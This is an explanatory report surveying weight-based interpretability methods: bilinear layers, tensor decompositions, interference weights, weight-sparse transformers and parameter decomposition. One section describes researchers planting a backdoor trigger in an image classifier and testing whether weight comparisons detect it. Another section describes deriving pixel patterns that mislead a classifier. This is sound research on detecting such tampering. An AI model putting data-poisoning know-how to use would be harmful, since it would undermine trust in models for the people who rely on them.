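The entry Bₖᵢⱼ describes exactly how inputs i and j together affect output k, for every input vector.

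The formula for B already writes it as a sum of rank-one terms, one for each neuron h. Every entry of a rank-one term is the product of three numbers, one from each of three vectors. Such a sum is called a CP decomposition, and it resembles the way SVD writes a matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces. Unlike a matrix's terms, a tensor's can be unique even if their directions are not perpendicular, which is appealing because features in superposition are not all perpendicular either. The survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues, 2026) gives a standard condition that guarantees uniqueness. For a tensor of size 512 in all three directions, the condition can hold for at most 767 terms. Pearce and colleagues' smallest language model has 512 dimensions but 2,048 neurons per layer, so the condition can't guarantee that the neurons' terms are the only possible ones.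 Finding the smallest number of terms is also intractable in general.

### One output at a time

Pearce and colleagues therefore mostly used a simpler method, which examines one output direction at a time. Choosing a direction u reduces the tensor to a matrix Q, and the output along u is xᵀQx, known as a quadratic form. Since xᵢxⱼ equals xⱼxᵢ, one can replace each entry of Q by its average with its mirror image without changing the output. This makes Q symmetric, so it has perpendicular eigenvectors e₁, e₂ and so on, and

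xᵀQx = λ₁(e₁·x)² + λ₂(e₂·x)² + …

Each term depends on a single direction, and the eigenvalue λ gives its strength and sign.

The simplest example is a neuron that multiplies two inputs, x₁x₂. Its symmetric matrix has the rows (0, ½) and (½, 0). This matrix turns (1, 1) into (½, ½) and (1, −1) into (−½, ½), so the eigenvalues are ½ and −½. After scaling both eigenvectors to length one, the formula becomes

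x₁x₂ = ½((x₁ + x₂)/√2)² − ½((x₁ − x₂)/√2)²

For the input (3, 2), this gives 6.25 − 0.25 = 6. If only one input is nonzero, as in (1, 0), the two terms are equal and cancel, so the neuron responds only when both inputs are nonzero. This behavior appears in the weights as a pair of opposite eigenvalues.

### Image classifiers

Pearce and colleagues trained their image classifiers on MNIST digits and Fashion-MNIST clothing. Each classifier has a linear map from pixels to 512 dimensions, one bilinear layer and a linear output for each class. The output weights for a class provide the direction u, so the eigenvectors can be found without running the network. The weights of the first linear map can then be used to display each eigenvector as an image.

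For the digit 5, the two strongest positive eigenvectors respond to the top horizontal stroke in slightly different positions, and the next two respond to the bottom of the digit. Negative eigenvectors count against a digit. The strongest negative eigenvector for 4 shows a stroke that would turn a 4 into a 9. On Fashion-MNIST, the eigenvectors mostly detect edges, such as the gap between trouser legs.

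Each digit has 512 eigenvectors, but keeping only a few per digit lowered accuracy by about 0.01%. The strongest eigenvectors also stayed similar when Pearce and colleagues retrained the network, with cosine similarities between 0.8 and 0.9.

When the model was trained on images without added noise, the eigenvectors concentrated on a few outlying pixels, a sign of overfitting. Adding moderate noise made them look more like digits and raised test accuracy from 97.6% to 98.1%.

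Pearce and colleagues used the overfitting to predict how the network would fail. They took the ten strongest positive eigenvectors for a digit and, without running the network, calculated a pattern of pixels that overlaps with one of them and not with the other nine. Adding this pattern to an image should push the network towards that digit. When they tested such patterns on images, accuracy fell much further than it did with shuffled versions of the same patterns, and the network often chose the intended digit.

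For the network trained without noise, they restricted the pattern to pixels near the border that are active in fewer than 1% of images, and it still worked. Because these pixels are so rarely on, someone who studied activations on ordinary digits would mostly have missed this behaviour, which can be found from the weights.

A second test used a task from a public interpretability challenge, in which a network must decide whether an image resembles either a secret picture of a 1 or that picture's negative. Earlier solvers had needed the dataset and a hint. Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear network on the task and found one large eigenvalue, with an eigenvector that looked like the secret picture. One eigenvector can detect both the picture and its negative because their overlaps with it have opposite signs, and squaring removes the sign. This is a good check on the method, but the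 researchers already knew the answer, and the method doesn't work on the challenge's original network.

Pearce and colleagues also tried choosing the output directions from the weights, by flattening the tensor into a matrix and applying SVD. The first direction separated digits with a strong vertical line (1, 4 and 7) from those with a horizontal one, especially 5. They didn't find these directions easier to interpret than the digits. This hardly matters in an image classifier, since the classes are known.

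### Language models

A layer in the middle of a language model has no such list of named outputs, so Pearce and colleagues took their output directions from sparse autoencoders, which they trained on about 150 million tokens' worth of activations. They still computed the eigenvectors from the weights, but for output directions learned from data.

The main example comes from a six-layer model with 33 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories. One autoencoder feature is active on words like "not" and "never" and promotes positive words such as "good" and "safe". It is useful in a sentence like "she told her to stay away because it was not safe", where the story is negative but the next word is positive. A second feature does the opposite, and their output directions are nearly opposite, with a cosine of −0.975.

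The matrix for the first feature has two eigenvalues that stand out, 0.62 and −0.66. They are nearly equal and opposite, as they would be for the product x₁x₂, and the layer does seem to be multiplying two things. Input features for negative sentiment interact strongly with input features for negation, but neither kind does much alone. When Pearce and colleagues ran the model, the activation calculated from just these two eigenvectors had a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's actual activation, and 0.76 when activations were large.

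They describe this circuit as cherry-picked, so their test of many features matters more. It covers this model and two larger ones trained on web text, with 162 and 335 million parameters. A single eigenvector had an average correlation of about 0.65 with a feature's activation, and with two eigenvectors the correlation was above 0.75 for most features.

These figures include only inputs on which the feature was active. They show that a few eigenvectors can predict how strongly an active feature responds, but not whether they can also predict when it is off, as it is on a much larger number of inputs. Pearce and colleagues say that correlations are generally lower on those inputs.

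The result also depends heavily on the autoencoder. In the largest model, five autoencoders were trained on the same layer, each for twice as long as the last. The average correlation with two eigenvectors rose from 0.17 to 0.59, although the autoencoders' reconstruction error fell only from 0.17 to 0.15. One hopeful interpretation is that longer training brings the features closer to what the layer computes. If so, researchers could use the weights to check an autoencoder's quality, which its usual scores barely reflect.

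Eigenvectors, like singular vectors, also have the weakness of being perpendicular to each other. Pearce and colleagues expect this to cause problems when an output depends on many directions, and they don't guarantee that an eigenvector has only one meaning. They still conclude that weight-based interpretability is viable even for large language models. That conclusion goes well beyond their experiments, because the largest model they analysed has 335 million parameters and its output features came from activations.

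### Several layers at once

Eigenvectors describe one layer, but a circuit usually spans several. Stacked bilinear layers still compute a polynomial in the input, but its degree doubles with each layer, so a three-layer network computes a polynomial of degree eight. With 256 hidden dimensions, its full tensor would need about 10¹⁹ entries for each output, far too many to store.

Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025), in *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, found a way to decompose such a network without ever building the full tensor:

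1. Starting from the input, rewrite each layer so that its output directions are perpendicular and equally scaled, and move whatever is left over into the next layer. The network's function stays the same.
2. Starting from the output, calculate how much each direction between two layers contributes to the tensor of the whole network.
3. Remove the directions that contribute least.

Ordinary SVD ranks directions by their size within one layer, so it can rank a direction highly even if later layers don't use it. This method accounts for the later layers.

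They tested it on a three-layer network that recognises house numbers in street photographs (the SVHN dataset) with about 85% accuracy. Removing 70% of the hidden dimensions did not reduce accuracy, and removing 90% reduced it only slightly. The table shows the effective number of dimensions at each point in the network, a count that gives little weight to small singular values.

| Point in the network | SVD of separate layers | Whole-network method |
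|---|---|---|
| Before layer 1 | 83.4 | 2.1 |
| Before layer 2 | 165.9 | 3.3 |
| Before layer 3 | 100.5 | 13.3 |
| After layer 3 | 229.2 | 5.7 |

Some of the very low numbers are due to a constant input of 1, which Dooms and colleagues add at each layer so that the network can also use terms of lower degree. Without this constant, the whole-network method gives about 14 dimensions everywhere, still far fewer than SVD does.

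The constant also accounts for about 90% of the squared or overall size of the interactions in the first two layers, so these layers mostly multiply their inputs by 1 and are close to linear. This made it easy to trace the third layer's eigenvectors back to the pixels, where they look like typical digits.

It also makes this network a fairly easy test. One bilinear layer reaches 83.8% on the same task and three reach 85.4%, so the extra depth adds little, and the decomposition confirms that the network hardly uses it. Dooms and colleagues expect deeper models to have more complicated interactions that are harder to interpret.

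### Comparing two networks by their weights

An exact tensor can also be used to check whether two networks compute the same function. Comparing their matrices directly is unreliable because different weights can give the same function. For example, a neuron with w = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1) and a neuron with w = (0, 1) and v = (1, 0) both compute x₁x₂, but the cosine between their w vectors is 0.

Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, introduced a measure called tensor similarity in May 2026. It is the cosine between two networks' tensors A and B:

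sim(A, B) = ⟨A, B⟩ / (‖A‖ ‖B‖)

The inner product ⟨A, B⟩ ignores the order of the inputs, so the two neurons in the example score 1. For a single layer, the score is 1 exactly when the two functions are the same up to a positive factor. Renumbering or rescaling neurons does not change the score.

They recommend weighting the entries so that ⟨A, B⟩ equals the average product of the two networks' outputs over inputs drawn from a normal distribution. The calculation uses no data, but it assumes that inputs follow this distribution, with all directions equally common.

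For deep networks, the similarity calculation accounts for the order of inputs separately in each layer, because doing so for the whole tensor would take too much computation. As a result, a low score between two deep networks doesn't prove that they behave differently. For example, one network might multiply x₁x₂ by x₃x₄, and another might multiply x₁x₃ by x₂x₄. Both compute the same product, but their tensors have no nonzero entries in the same positions, and the layer-by-layer calculation gives a similarity of 0.

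The clearest experiments used a network with one bilinear layer. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained it on the house-number digits 0 to 4, added the other digits one at a time, then removed the 9s and finally put them back. When they compared versions of the network saved along the way, using only the part of the tensor that feeds the output for 9, the versions fell into two groups, depending on whether their latest training stage included 9s. The grouping was much less clear when they compared the versions' outputs or matrices.

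They then planted a backdoor by adding a small black diamond to 10% of the training images and changing the labels of those images to 9. The trained network classified 96% of images with the diamond as 9, while its accuracy on clean test images was still 81%. The table shows how well each measure separated networks saved before the attack from those saved after it. The score is the average similarity within the two groups minus the average similarity between them.

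| Measure | Inputs needed | Separation |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of outputs | Clean images | 0.09 |
| Cosine between weight matrices | None | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity, whole network | None | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, output 9 only | None | 0.43 |
| Similarity of outputs | Images with the diamond | 0.62 |

Testing on images with the diamond works best, but it requires already knowing the trigger. Tensor similarity is clearly the best of the other measures. It would not be enough to catch a real attack, though, because it requires a copy of the network from before the attack, and ordinary training on more 9s would change the same part of the tensor. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that their work does more to show how to detect a change than how to find the components responsible.

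In a third experiment, a network learned to add numbers modulo 113. Its accuracy on new examples jumped from chance to perfect, a phenomenon called grokking. But tensor similarity showed that the network kept reorganising long after the jump.

The largest test was a two-layer language model with 2.9 million parameters and no MLPs. Its attention heads multiply two linear attention patterns instead of using softmax, so the whole model is polynomial apart from a final rescaling. Across 101 saved versions, tensor similarity showed several distinct phases of training, while other measures mostly just separated the earliest versions from the rest. These phases are harder to verify than the backdoor because they were not planted deliberately.

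Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues also checked how much the bell-curve assumption matters. They trained small networks to find the second-largest of four numbers, drawing the numbers from nine different distributions. For eight of the distributions, tensor similarity correlated above 0.9 with the similarity of outputs on the actual inputs. In the ninth, the last number was always −10, and the correlation was only 0.61. The network had learned never to choose that number, so many of its weights no longer affected the answer but still affected the tensor. Real data probably leaves many directions unused in the same way.

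### The cost of changing the architecture

The main limitation of all this work is that hardly any deployed models use bilinear layers. Most current language models use gated layers with a nonlinearity, usually SwiGLU, and these have no exact tensor of this kind. Like training a model to have mostly zero weights, using bilinear layers makes interpretation easier by changing the model.

Supporters reply that the change barely reduces performance. Pearce and colleagues cite earlier experiments by Noam Shazeer, in which bilinear layers beat ordinary ReLU layers at language modelling and came close to SwiGLU. They also trained bilinear and SwiGLU models of about 30 million parameters on children's stories. After the same number of passes through the data, the bilinear model had a loss of 1.337 and the SwiGLU model 1.321. The SwiGLU model needed 6% fewer passes to match the bilinear model's loss.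 After the same training time, the bilinear model had a loss of 1.337 and the SwiGLU model 1.336.

The drop in performance was similar or slightly larger on images. In Dooms and colleagues' experiments with one to four layers, bilinear networks were 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points less accurate than ReLU networks.

An existing model can perhaps be made bilinear as well. Tarasov and colleagues say that a bilinear model has to be trained from scratch, but Pearce and colleagues tried converting TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters. SwiGLU's nonlinearity, x·sigmoid(βx), becomes the linear function x/2 when β is 0, so they lowered β gradually to 0 over 120 million tokens and then trained for another 280 million. The final loss was 2.217, compared with 2.168 for the same model trained for equally long without the change. The gap is small, and the retraining used far fewer tokens than the three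 trillion TinyLlama had originally seen.

This makes the reply fairly convincing for small models. It is less convincing for the largest ones, where developers would need a strong reason to accept the expense of even 6% more data. Pearce and colleagues also measured only the converted model's loss, so it is unclear whether it works in the same way as the original. A circuit found in the converted model might not exist in the original.

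An otherwise standard transformer with bilinear MLPs still uses softmax attention and layer normalisation, so each MLP can be written exactly as a tensor but the whole model cannot. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues argue that polynomial models would be worth studying as test beds for interpretability methods even if they never matched standard models.

### Why stacking matrices is not enough

Tarasov and colleagues explain why putting an ordinary model's matrices into a tensor doesn't avoid the need for retraining. The three matrices of a gated layer can be stacked into a block with three indices, but the first index only records which matrix a number came from and plays no part in the layer's computation.

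For example, a bilinear neuron with w = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1) computes x₁x₂, which is −6 for the input (−2, 3). If the neuron instead applies ReLU to w·x before multiplying, it outputs 0 for the same input. Both neurons have the same stacked weights, so no decomposition of the stack could distinguish them. Rescaling a gated neuron's weights in a way that preserves its function also changes the stack, but it leaves the bilinear tensor B the same because B contains only products of the weights.

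Stacks are still useful for compression. Several methods in the survey stack the matrices of many attention heads and save memory by storing their common structure once. But Tarasov and colleagues cite evidence that the closest approximation to a model's weights need not be the one that best preserves its behaviour, so even a very accurate decomposition of a stack may be of little help in understanding how the model works.

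Other tensor methods work on ordinary models but need input data. TensorLens, another method in the survey, writes a whole standard transformer as one tensor, which has to be recalculated for every input. In *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026) train a bilinear autoencoder on the activations of an unchanged language model. They can then analyse the autoencoder's features from its own weights, rather than from the language model's weights.

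## Strong weights that have no effect

Some large connections in a network's weights are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. These interference weights arise from superposition, because features that share a direction also share its connections.

Suppose a model has one feature for French verbs and one for Python keywords, which never occur together in its training data. The model can save space by writing both features to the first dimension of a two-dimensional stream and using the second to mark code. A French verb then gives (1, 0) and a Python keyword gives (1, 1). A later neuron adds the two numbers, subtracts 1.5 and applies ReLU, so it outputs 0.5 for the keyword and 0 for the verb.

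Both features write along (1, 0) and the neuron reads along (1, 1), so the weights link each feature to the neuron with a strength of 1. Researchers call this product of a write direction and a later read direction a virtual weight, because the model doesn't store it as a single number. By this measure, French verbs affect the neuron as strongly as Python keywords do, but no training input ever uses the French link. The link is still real, because if somebody wrote a French comment in a Python file, the stream would be (1, 1) and the neuron would fire.

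More generally, suppose a neuron should respond to each feature j with strength aⱼ, and its read direction is the sum of the feature directions dⱼ multiplied by these strengths. If the directions have length one, the virtual weight from feature i is

aᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ aⱼ(dⱼ·dᵢ)

The first term is the intended link. The second comes from every other feature that overlaps with feature i, in proportion to the overlap, as the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains. In the example, the intended link from French verbs is 0 and the overlap adds 1. The virtual weight is the sum of the two terms, so we can't tell from it how much each contributes.

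### From a toy model to a trained one

In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) chose a matrix of connections between 128 features and trained a small network to imitate it through a bottleneck of 16 dimensions, so they knew which connections were intended. The real and interference weights overlapped in size, so no cutoff could separate them. In a simpler version, they trained two networks from different random seeds. The real weights were large in both, while the interference weights in one network were unrelated to those in the other.

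In another test, two sets of 100 features never occurred together. The weights between the sets varied more than those within a set, and some were very large and negative. We would expect this if training does little to constrain weights that no input uses.

Olah and colleagues gave two definitions of an interference weight. The first compares a weight with its intended value, which nobody knows for a real model. Under the second, a weight is interference if removing it would leave the loss unchanged or lower it. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026), Turner, Wu and Batson at Anthropic applied the second definition to a 2.9-million-parameter, one-layer transformer they had trained on ordinary text and code.

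A neuron in the model's single MLP often responds to several unrelated things, so a transcoder replaced the MLP. A transcoder is a wide layer that learns to reproduce an MLP's output from its input while using only a few of its features at a time. Each feature reads one direction and writes one direction, like a neuron, but is more likely to have a single meaning. Writing out every link between tokens, positions, features and outputs gave about 331 million virtual weights.

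They measured two things about these weights. Effectiveness estimates how much the model's predictions would change without the weight. For a weight w that leads directly to an output token, it is

½w² × the average of s²p(1 − p)

where s is the activation of the weight's source and p is the probability the model gives to the token. If s is always 1, a weight of 1 into a token with a probability of 0.2 has an effectiveness of 0.08. A weight of 2 into a token with a probability of 0.0001 has an effectiveness of only 0.0002. Helpfulness is the average rise in the loss when one removes the weight, so it is negative for a harmful weight.

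The clearest interference weight is the largest weight on the direct path from the token "IN" to the output. "IN" comes just before the final "E" in "ACETYLCHOLINE", but this weight promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever it affects a prediction, it makes the prediction worse. Its effectiveness is about a thousand times lower than that of the token's most effective weights. Sorting by effectiveness instead of size puts "T" first and "E" second, and both are sensible continuations.

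A feature's largest weights sometimes indicate what it responds to. For example, a feature for Chinese text has its largest weights into a Chinese full stop and the bytes that begin Chinese characters. But a feature that responds to the ends of French words has its largest weights into Arabic script, which is misleading.

A large weight can also be misleading because another path cancels its effect. One feature fires strongly only on line breaks, but its largest positive inputs come from positions in the text. Position also reaches the feature through attention, and the two contributions sum to a roughly constant value. Anyone who read only the direct weights would wrongly conclude that the feature tracks position.

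The most effective virtual weights were nearly all helpful, but helpful and harmful weights were mixed together at moderate effectiveness. Removing the least effective 70% raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, from about 3.38, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. The remaining 15% still came to about 50 million weights, about 17 times the model's parameter count. Turner and colleagues suspect they need a better set of features, since a better way of scoring the same weights would probably not help much.

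The toy model is easier to clean up. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) learned a ranking of the toy model's virtual weights, and keeping only the top ones gave a lower loss than keeping them all. The language model has no known circuit to check the result against, and the transcoder's features may be imperfect. The "utions" example avoids the problem of imperfect features because it involves only tokens. The language model's loss was still falling when training stopped, so further training might have corrected some harmful weights. But interference weights remained in toy models that had finished training, so stopping early is probably not the whole explanation.

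Both measures need data. Turner and colleagues estimated effectiveness on about 537 million tokens and, for a sample of weights, helpfulness on a billion tokens. They got the list of possible links from the weights and ran the model to find out which ones mattered.

### Describing features by their connections

WeightLens tries to describe transcoder features with much less data. Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, applied it to GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. It works through the layers from first to last:

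1. Multiply a feature's read direction by the token embeddings, and keep tokens whose scores are far above the rest.
2. Find earlier features with unusually strong links to this one, and add the tokens that describe them.
3. Run each candidate token through the model by itself, and keep it only if the feature activates.

The third step uses little data, but training the transcoder uses much more, because it learns from activations. Turner and colleagues trained theirs on about 1.6 billion activation samples, for a one-layer model. WeightLens therefore reads the weights of a second network, fitted to the first one's behaviour on a sample of text. The two networks may be closely related. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) argues that many transcoder features are close to single neurons, and describes features for the word "red" whose weights nearly match combinations of a few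 neurons' weights.

WeightLens found a description for 58.8% of features in GPT-2, 32.7% in Gemma and 25.4% in Llama. The table compares its descriptions for Gemma with two activation-based sets, one from Neuronpedia and one from MaxAct*, with results averaged over the ten layers tested. Neuronpedia is a public website for browsing features, and MaxAct* is a method that shows a language model 15 examples from a feature's 1,000 strongest activations.

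| Score | WeightLens | Neuronpedia | MaxAct* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity: texts written from the description activate the feature | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Responsiveness: real texts that fit the description activate it more than others | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Purity: texts that don't fit leave it inactive | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Faithfulness: changing the feature changes the output as described | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

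A list of specific tokens makes it easy to write a text that activates the feature, which explains the high clarity. The lower purity suggests that features also respond to things the list leaves out. Golimblevskaia and colleagues claim that WeightLens matches activation-based methods only for features that respond to particular tokens regardless of context. Activation-based descriptions also work best for these features, so WeightLens helps little with features that are harder to describe. The faithfulness scores are too low to favour any method.

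An example from the paper shows why the third step is necessary. Feature 8684 in layer 20 of Gemma (L20F8684) activates on forms of the word "all", but the tokens most strongly linked to it are "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", none of which activates it. Presumably the twenty layers between the embeddings and this feature change the signal too much for the direct link to reliably indicate what activates it.

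L20F8684's link to an earlier feature, L18F8684, is much more informative. The earlier feature's strongest token links are to "All", "all" and "ALL". On the prompt "The team completed all", the embedding of "all" contributed 60.67 to the earlier feature's activation, far more than anything else did. The earlier feature contributed 8.03 to L20F8684, nearly as much as the 8.91 that came directly from the embedding. These figures come from one prompt, and the researchers don't guarantee that the link matters wherever "all" occurs.

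Links between features can also be misleading. L21F199 responds to insects that live on plants, but one of its strongest links is from a feature about questions and FAQs. Testing each token by itself removes such links, though it may remove real ones too. L3F9607 fires on Python code that draws plots and has a strong link from a feature for words like "plots". The word alone doesn't activate L3F9607, so WeightLens drops the link, even though it may well matter inside code.

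Weighting the links by data is another way to reduce the noise. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes a test with ten groups of similar-looking features, in which suppressing only one feature per group changed the model's answer. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to identify that feature and was scored on a scale where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. It scored 0.457 when given the texts that most activated each feature, and 0.381 when also given the later features each one connects to. The researchers had ranked these connections using how often features are active together. They didn't test unweighted connections, so it isn't clear how much the data helped.

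### Training models with few weights

A more drastic remedy is to train a model with few nonzero weights. In November 2025, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, described OpenAI models trained this way on Python code. After each training step, the researchers set all but the largest entries of every weight matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

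They still used task data to find the circuits. For each of 20 simple tasks, they ran the model on examples and searched for the smallest set of parts that could do the task with every other part frozen at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well.

One circuit closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit uses 9 of the 41 connections its main parts have to the rest of the network. Gao and colleagues think someone could work this circuit out without task data. They are less hopeful about a circuit that counts nested brackets, because its six main channels have 283 connections, and parts left out of their simplified description have another 1,217. They still understood it well enough to predict that the model would fail on long lists, because it averages its bracket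 signal over the whole text and a long list should dilute that signal. The model did close the brackets wrongly on long lists.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. Making a model of a given size sparser shrinks its circuits but worsens its predictions. Larger models improve this trade-off, but *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, says keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remains difficult. Gao and colleagues also trained sparse models to mirror an ordinary one. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in a sparse model and translated the change back to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became more likely to output the other quotation mark. This could eventually make the method useful for existing models, but they describe the results as preliminary.

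A small circuit may also misrepresent what the model does. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) mostly reproduced the smaller circuits, then searched for one that did a nonsense task, outputting "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. About 30 parts were enough for over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for choosing between "he" and "she". In another test, a model gave the right pronoun 81% of the time on prompts with two names of the same gender, but many circuits extracted from it almost always failed on those prompts. Drori had replaced the removed parts with zeros instead of averages, which may have made the results worse. The fault lies in the search for circuits, so these results aren't evidence against sparse training itself.

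In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied when each weight matters across the whole training distribution, so they didn't have to choose tasks. They deleted a weight, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write short rules to predict those places. One rule, for example, is that a weight matters at the words "import" and "from".

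A rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied undid at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else undid at most 25%. The rule also had to apply to no more than half of all tokens. The table shows the share of nonzero MLP weights whose rules passed on new text.

| Model | One new sample | Reliably, over ten samples |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 35.3% | 15.0% |
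| Drori's sparse model | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's ordinary model | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (ordinary) | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The study's abstract for a workshop at ICML 2026, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives figures of 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for ordinary ones, which match the results of the easier test. The stricter test lowers all the figures but makes the advantage of sparse models clearer. Part of that advantage may arise because deleting a single weight from an ordinary model rarely changes much, which leaves little for a rule to explain.

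Most weights in the sparse models still have no reliable explanation. Some may have a role the rules can't express, since nearly all the rules depend on one token or its neighbours. A rule also specifies only when a weight matters, not what it does in those cases. The new text came from the same distribution as the text used to write the rules, so the test doesn't show whether the rules would hold on other kinds of input.

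A large weight shows how strongly one part of a network would directly affect another if the first were active and nothing counteracted it. The inputs determine whether this ever happens and whether it changes a prediction. A weight of exactly zero is more conclusive because it rules out that direct effect for every input, including untested ones.

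## Decomposing weights with the help of data

In most of the studies so far, researchers took candidate parts or connections from the weights and then ran the model to see which ones mattered. Parameter decomposition combines these steps by running the network on inputs to work out how to split its weights into parts that add up to the original weights. This report therefore doesn't count it as a weight-based method, although it finds parts of the weights rather than directions in the activations.

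### Three aims

In January 2025, *Interpretability in Parameter Space* set out three aims for a good decomposition:

- **Faithfulness.** The parts add up to the original weights.
- **Minimality.** The network needs as few parts as possible on any one input.
- **Simplicity.** Each part involves as little machinery as possible, such as one direction in one layer. Without this aim, the whole network could count as a single part.

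SVD achieves faithfulness, since its pieces add up to the matrix, but not minimality. Suppose a matrix stores three features as arrows 120 degrees apart in a plane, so its columns are (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). SVD gives only two pieces, because the plane has two dimensions. One piece can produce the horizontal coordinate and the other the vertical one. If only the second feature is on, the output is (−0.5, 0.87), which needs both pieces. If we instead split the matrix into its three columns, each padded with zeros, the pieces still add up to the matrix, but an input with one feature needs only one of them.

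The columns are better than the SVD pieces only if features tend to occur one at a time. If every input contained all three features in varying amounts, each input would need all three columns but only two SVD pieces. The matrix alone doesn't determine which case applies, so minimality is defined only relative to a set of inputs.

### From gradient estimates to random removal

In the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), each part is as large as the whole network. For each input, APD uses gradients to estimate how much each part contributes to the output. It then runs the network with only the sum of the k parts with the highest estimates, and adjusts those parts to bring the output closer to the original. Other loss terms push the sum of all the parts towards the original weights and each part towards low rank.

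*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, June 2025) described three problems with APD. Every part takes up as much memory as the network itself. Gradients often give a poor estimate of what removing a part would do. Researchers have to choose k in advance, though nobody knows how many parts a real model uses. Even in toy models, APD found the right parts only for a narrow range of settings.

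The stochastic version of parameter decomposition (SPD) splits each weight matrix into rank-one parts. Each part has one read direction and one write direction, like a piece of an SVD, but the directions of different parts don't have to be perpendicular, and there can be more parts than the matrix's rank. If a mechanism needs several directions or layers, researchers group its parts afterwards.

SPD also replaces k with a trained predictor, which gives each part an importance g between 0 and 1 on each input. If g is 0, removing any amount of the part should leave the output unchanged. If g is 1, the whole part has to stay. The loss has four terms:

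L = L_sum + β₁L_all + β₂L_layer + β₃L_few

- L_sum is the average squared difference between the original weights and the sum of the parts.
- L_all is the change in the network's output when random amounts of the parts in all layers are missing.
- L_layer is the same measure with parts missing from one layer at a time, which makes training less noisy.
- L_few is the sum of |g|ᵖ over all parts, where p is a positive number. It keeps the importances low.

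The β's set how much each term counts. The share of a part that stays is

m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. To follow one training step, take the three-arrow matrix as the whole network and its columns as the current parts:

1. Run the original network. With only the second feature on, at a strength of 1, the output is (−0.5, 0.87).
2. Predict the importances. Each part has its own small predictor, which receives the amount of the part's read direction in the input. These amounts are 0, 1 and 0, and suppose that the predicted importances are the same.
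3. Draw the random numbers, say 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The shares that stay are then 0.6, 1 and 0.2.
4. Run the network with these shares. The output is still (−0.5, 0.87), because the two shrunken columns belong to features that are off.
5. Add up the loss and adjust the parts and predictors along its gradient. The original weights stay fixed. Here every term is zero except L_few, which is 1.

If the parts were the two SVD pieces, the same input would require an importance of 1 for both, which would raise L_few to 2. If the vertical piece instead had an importance of 0 and a random number of 0.6, the output would be wrong, at (−0.5, 0.52).

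Removing random amounts of the unselected parts also rules out a kind of cheating that Braun and colleagues describe. A decomposition could include a separate part for every training input, designed to give the right output on that input alone. This lookup table would look perfect if the network ran with only the selected part, but the other parts spoil the output when random amounts of them stay in.

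### Toy models with known answers

Both methods did well on a toy model that squeezes many features through a few dimensions, where the right parts are the columns of the matrix. With 5 features in 2 dimensions and with 40 in 10, the average cosine between the directions they found and the true columns was at least 0.996. APD's columns were about 11% too short in the first case and 7% in the second, probably because its penalty on rank also shrinks the parts. SPD's lengths were right to within about 1%.

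Bushnaq and colleagues then inserted an identity matrix, which leaves the hidden dimensions unchanged. In the smaller model, the correct decomposition has five parts for the features and two for the identity matrix. SPD found these seven parts and left its spare parts close to zero, while APD did not find them. A transcoder could keep dividing such a layer into narrower features as its dictionary grew, a problem known as feature splitting.

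Another toy model computes 100 functions with only 50 neurons, so each function involves several neurons. Both methods found one part per function in the weights into the neurons. In the weights out of the neurons, APD found about 100 parts, whereas SPD found 50 that the network always uses together, which amounts to a single mechanism. Bushnaq and colleagues think SPD is right and that APD's k was badly chosen. However, they didn't know the right answer for the outgoing weights beforehand, so this comparison is a weaker test than the others.

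SPD also recovered functions spread over three layers, where APD had struggled. These results still varied with the random seed.

### A whole language model

In May 2026, Braun and colleagues decomposed every matrix of a small language model except its embedding and unembedding matrices. The model has four layers and 67 million parameters, and they had trained it on the Pile. Their version, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), makes two main changes to SPD:

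- **Adversarial removal.** Random removal rarely hits on the most damaging combination. VPD therefore also uses gradients to search for the amounts that change the output most, within the limits set by the importances.
- **A penalty on frequent use.** A single rank-one part can combine two unrelated mechanisms that never occur together. VPD charges more per use for parts that are important often, which makes two specialised parts cheaper than one shared part.

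VPD's predictor is also much larger than SPD's. It is a transformer that receives the model's activations from every layer and token position, including later positions. The layer sizes that Braun and colleagues list imply that it has about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model. Identifying which parts of the small model's weights matter on a given input therefore depends on this larger network.

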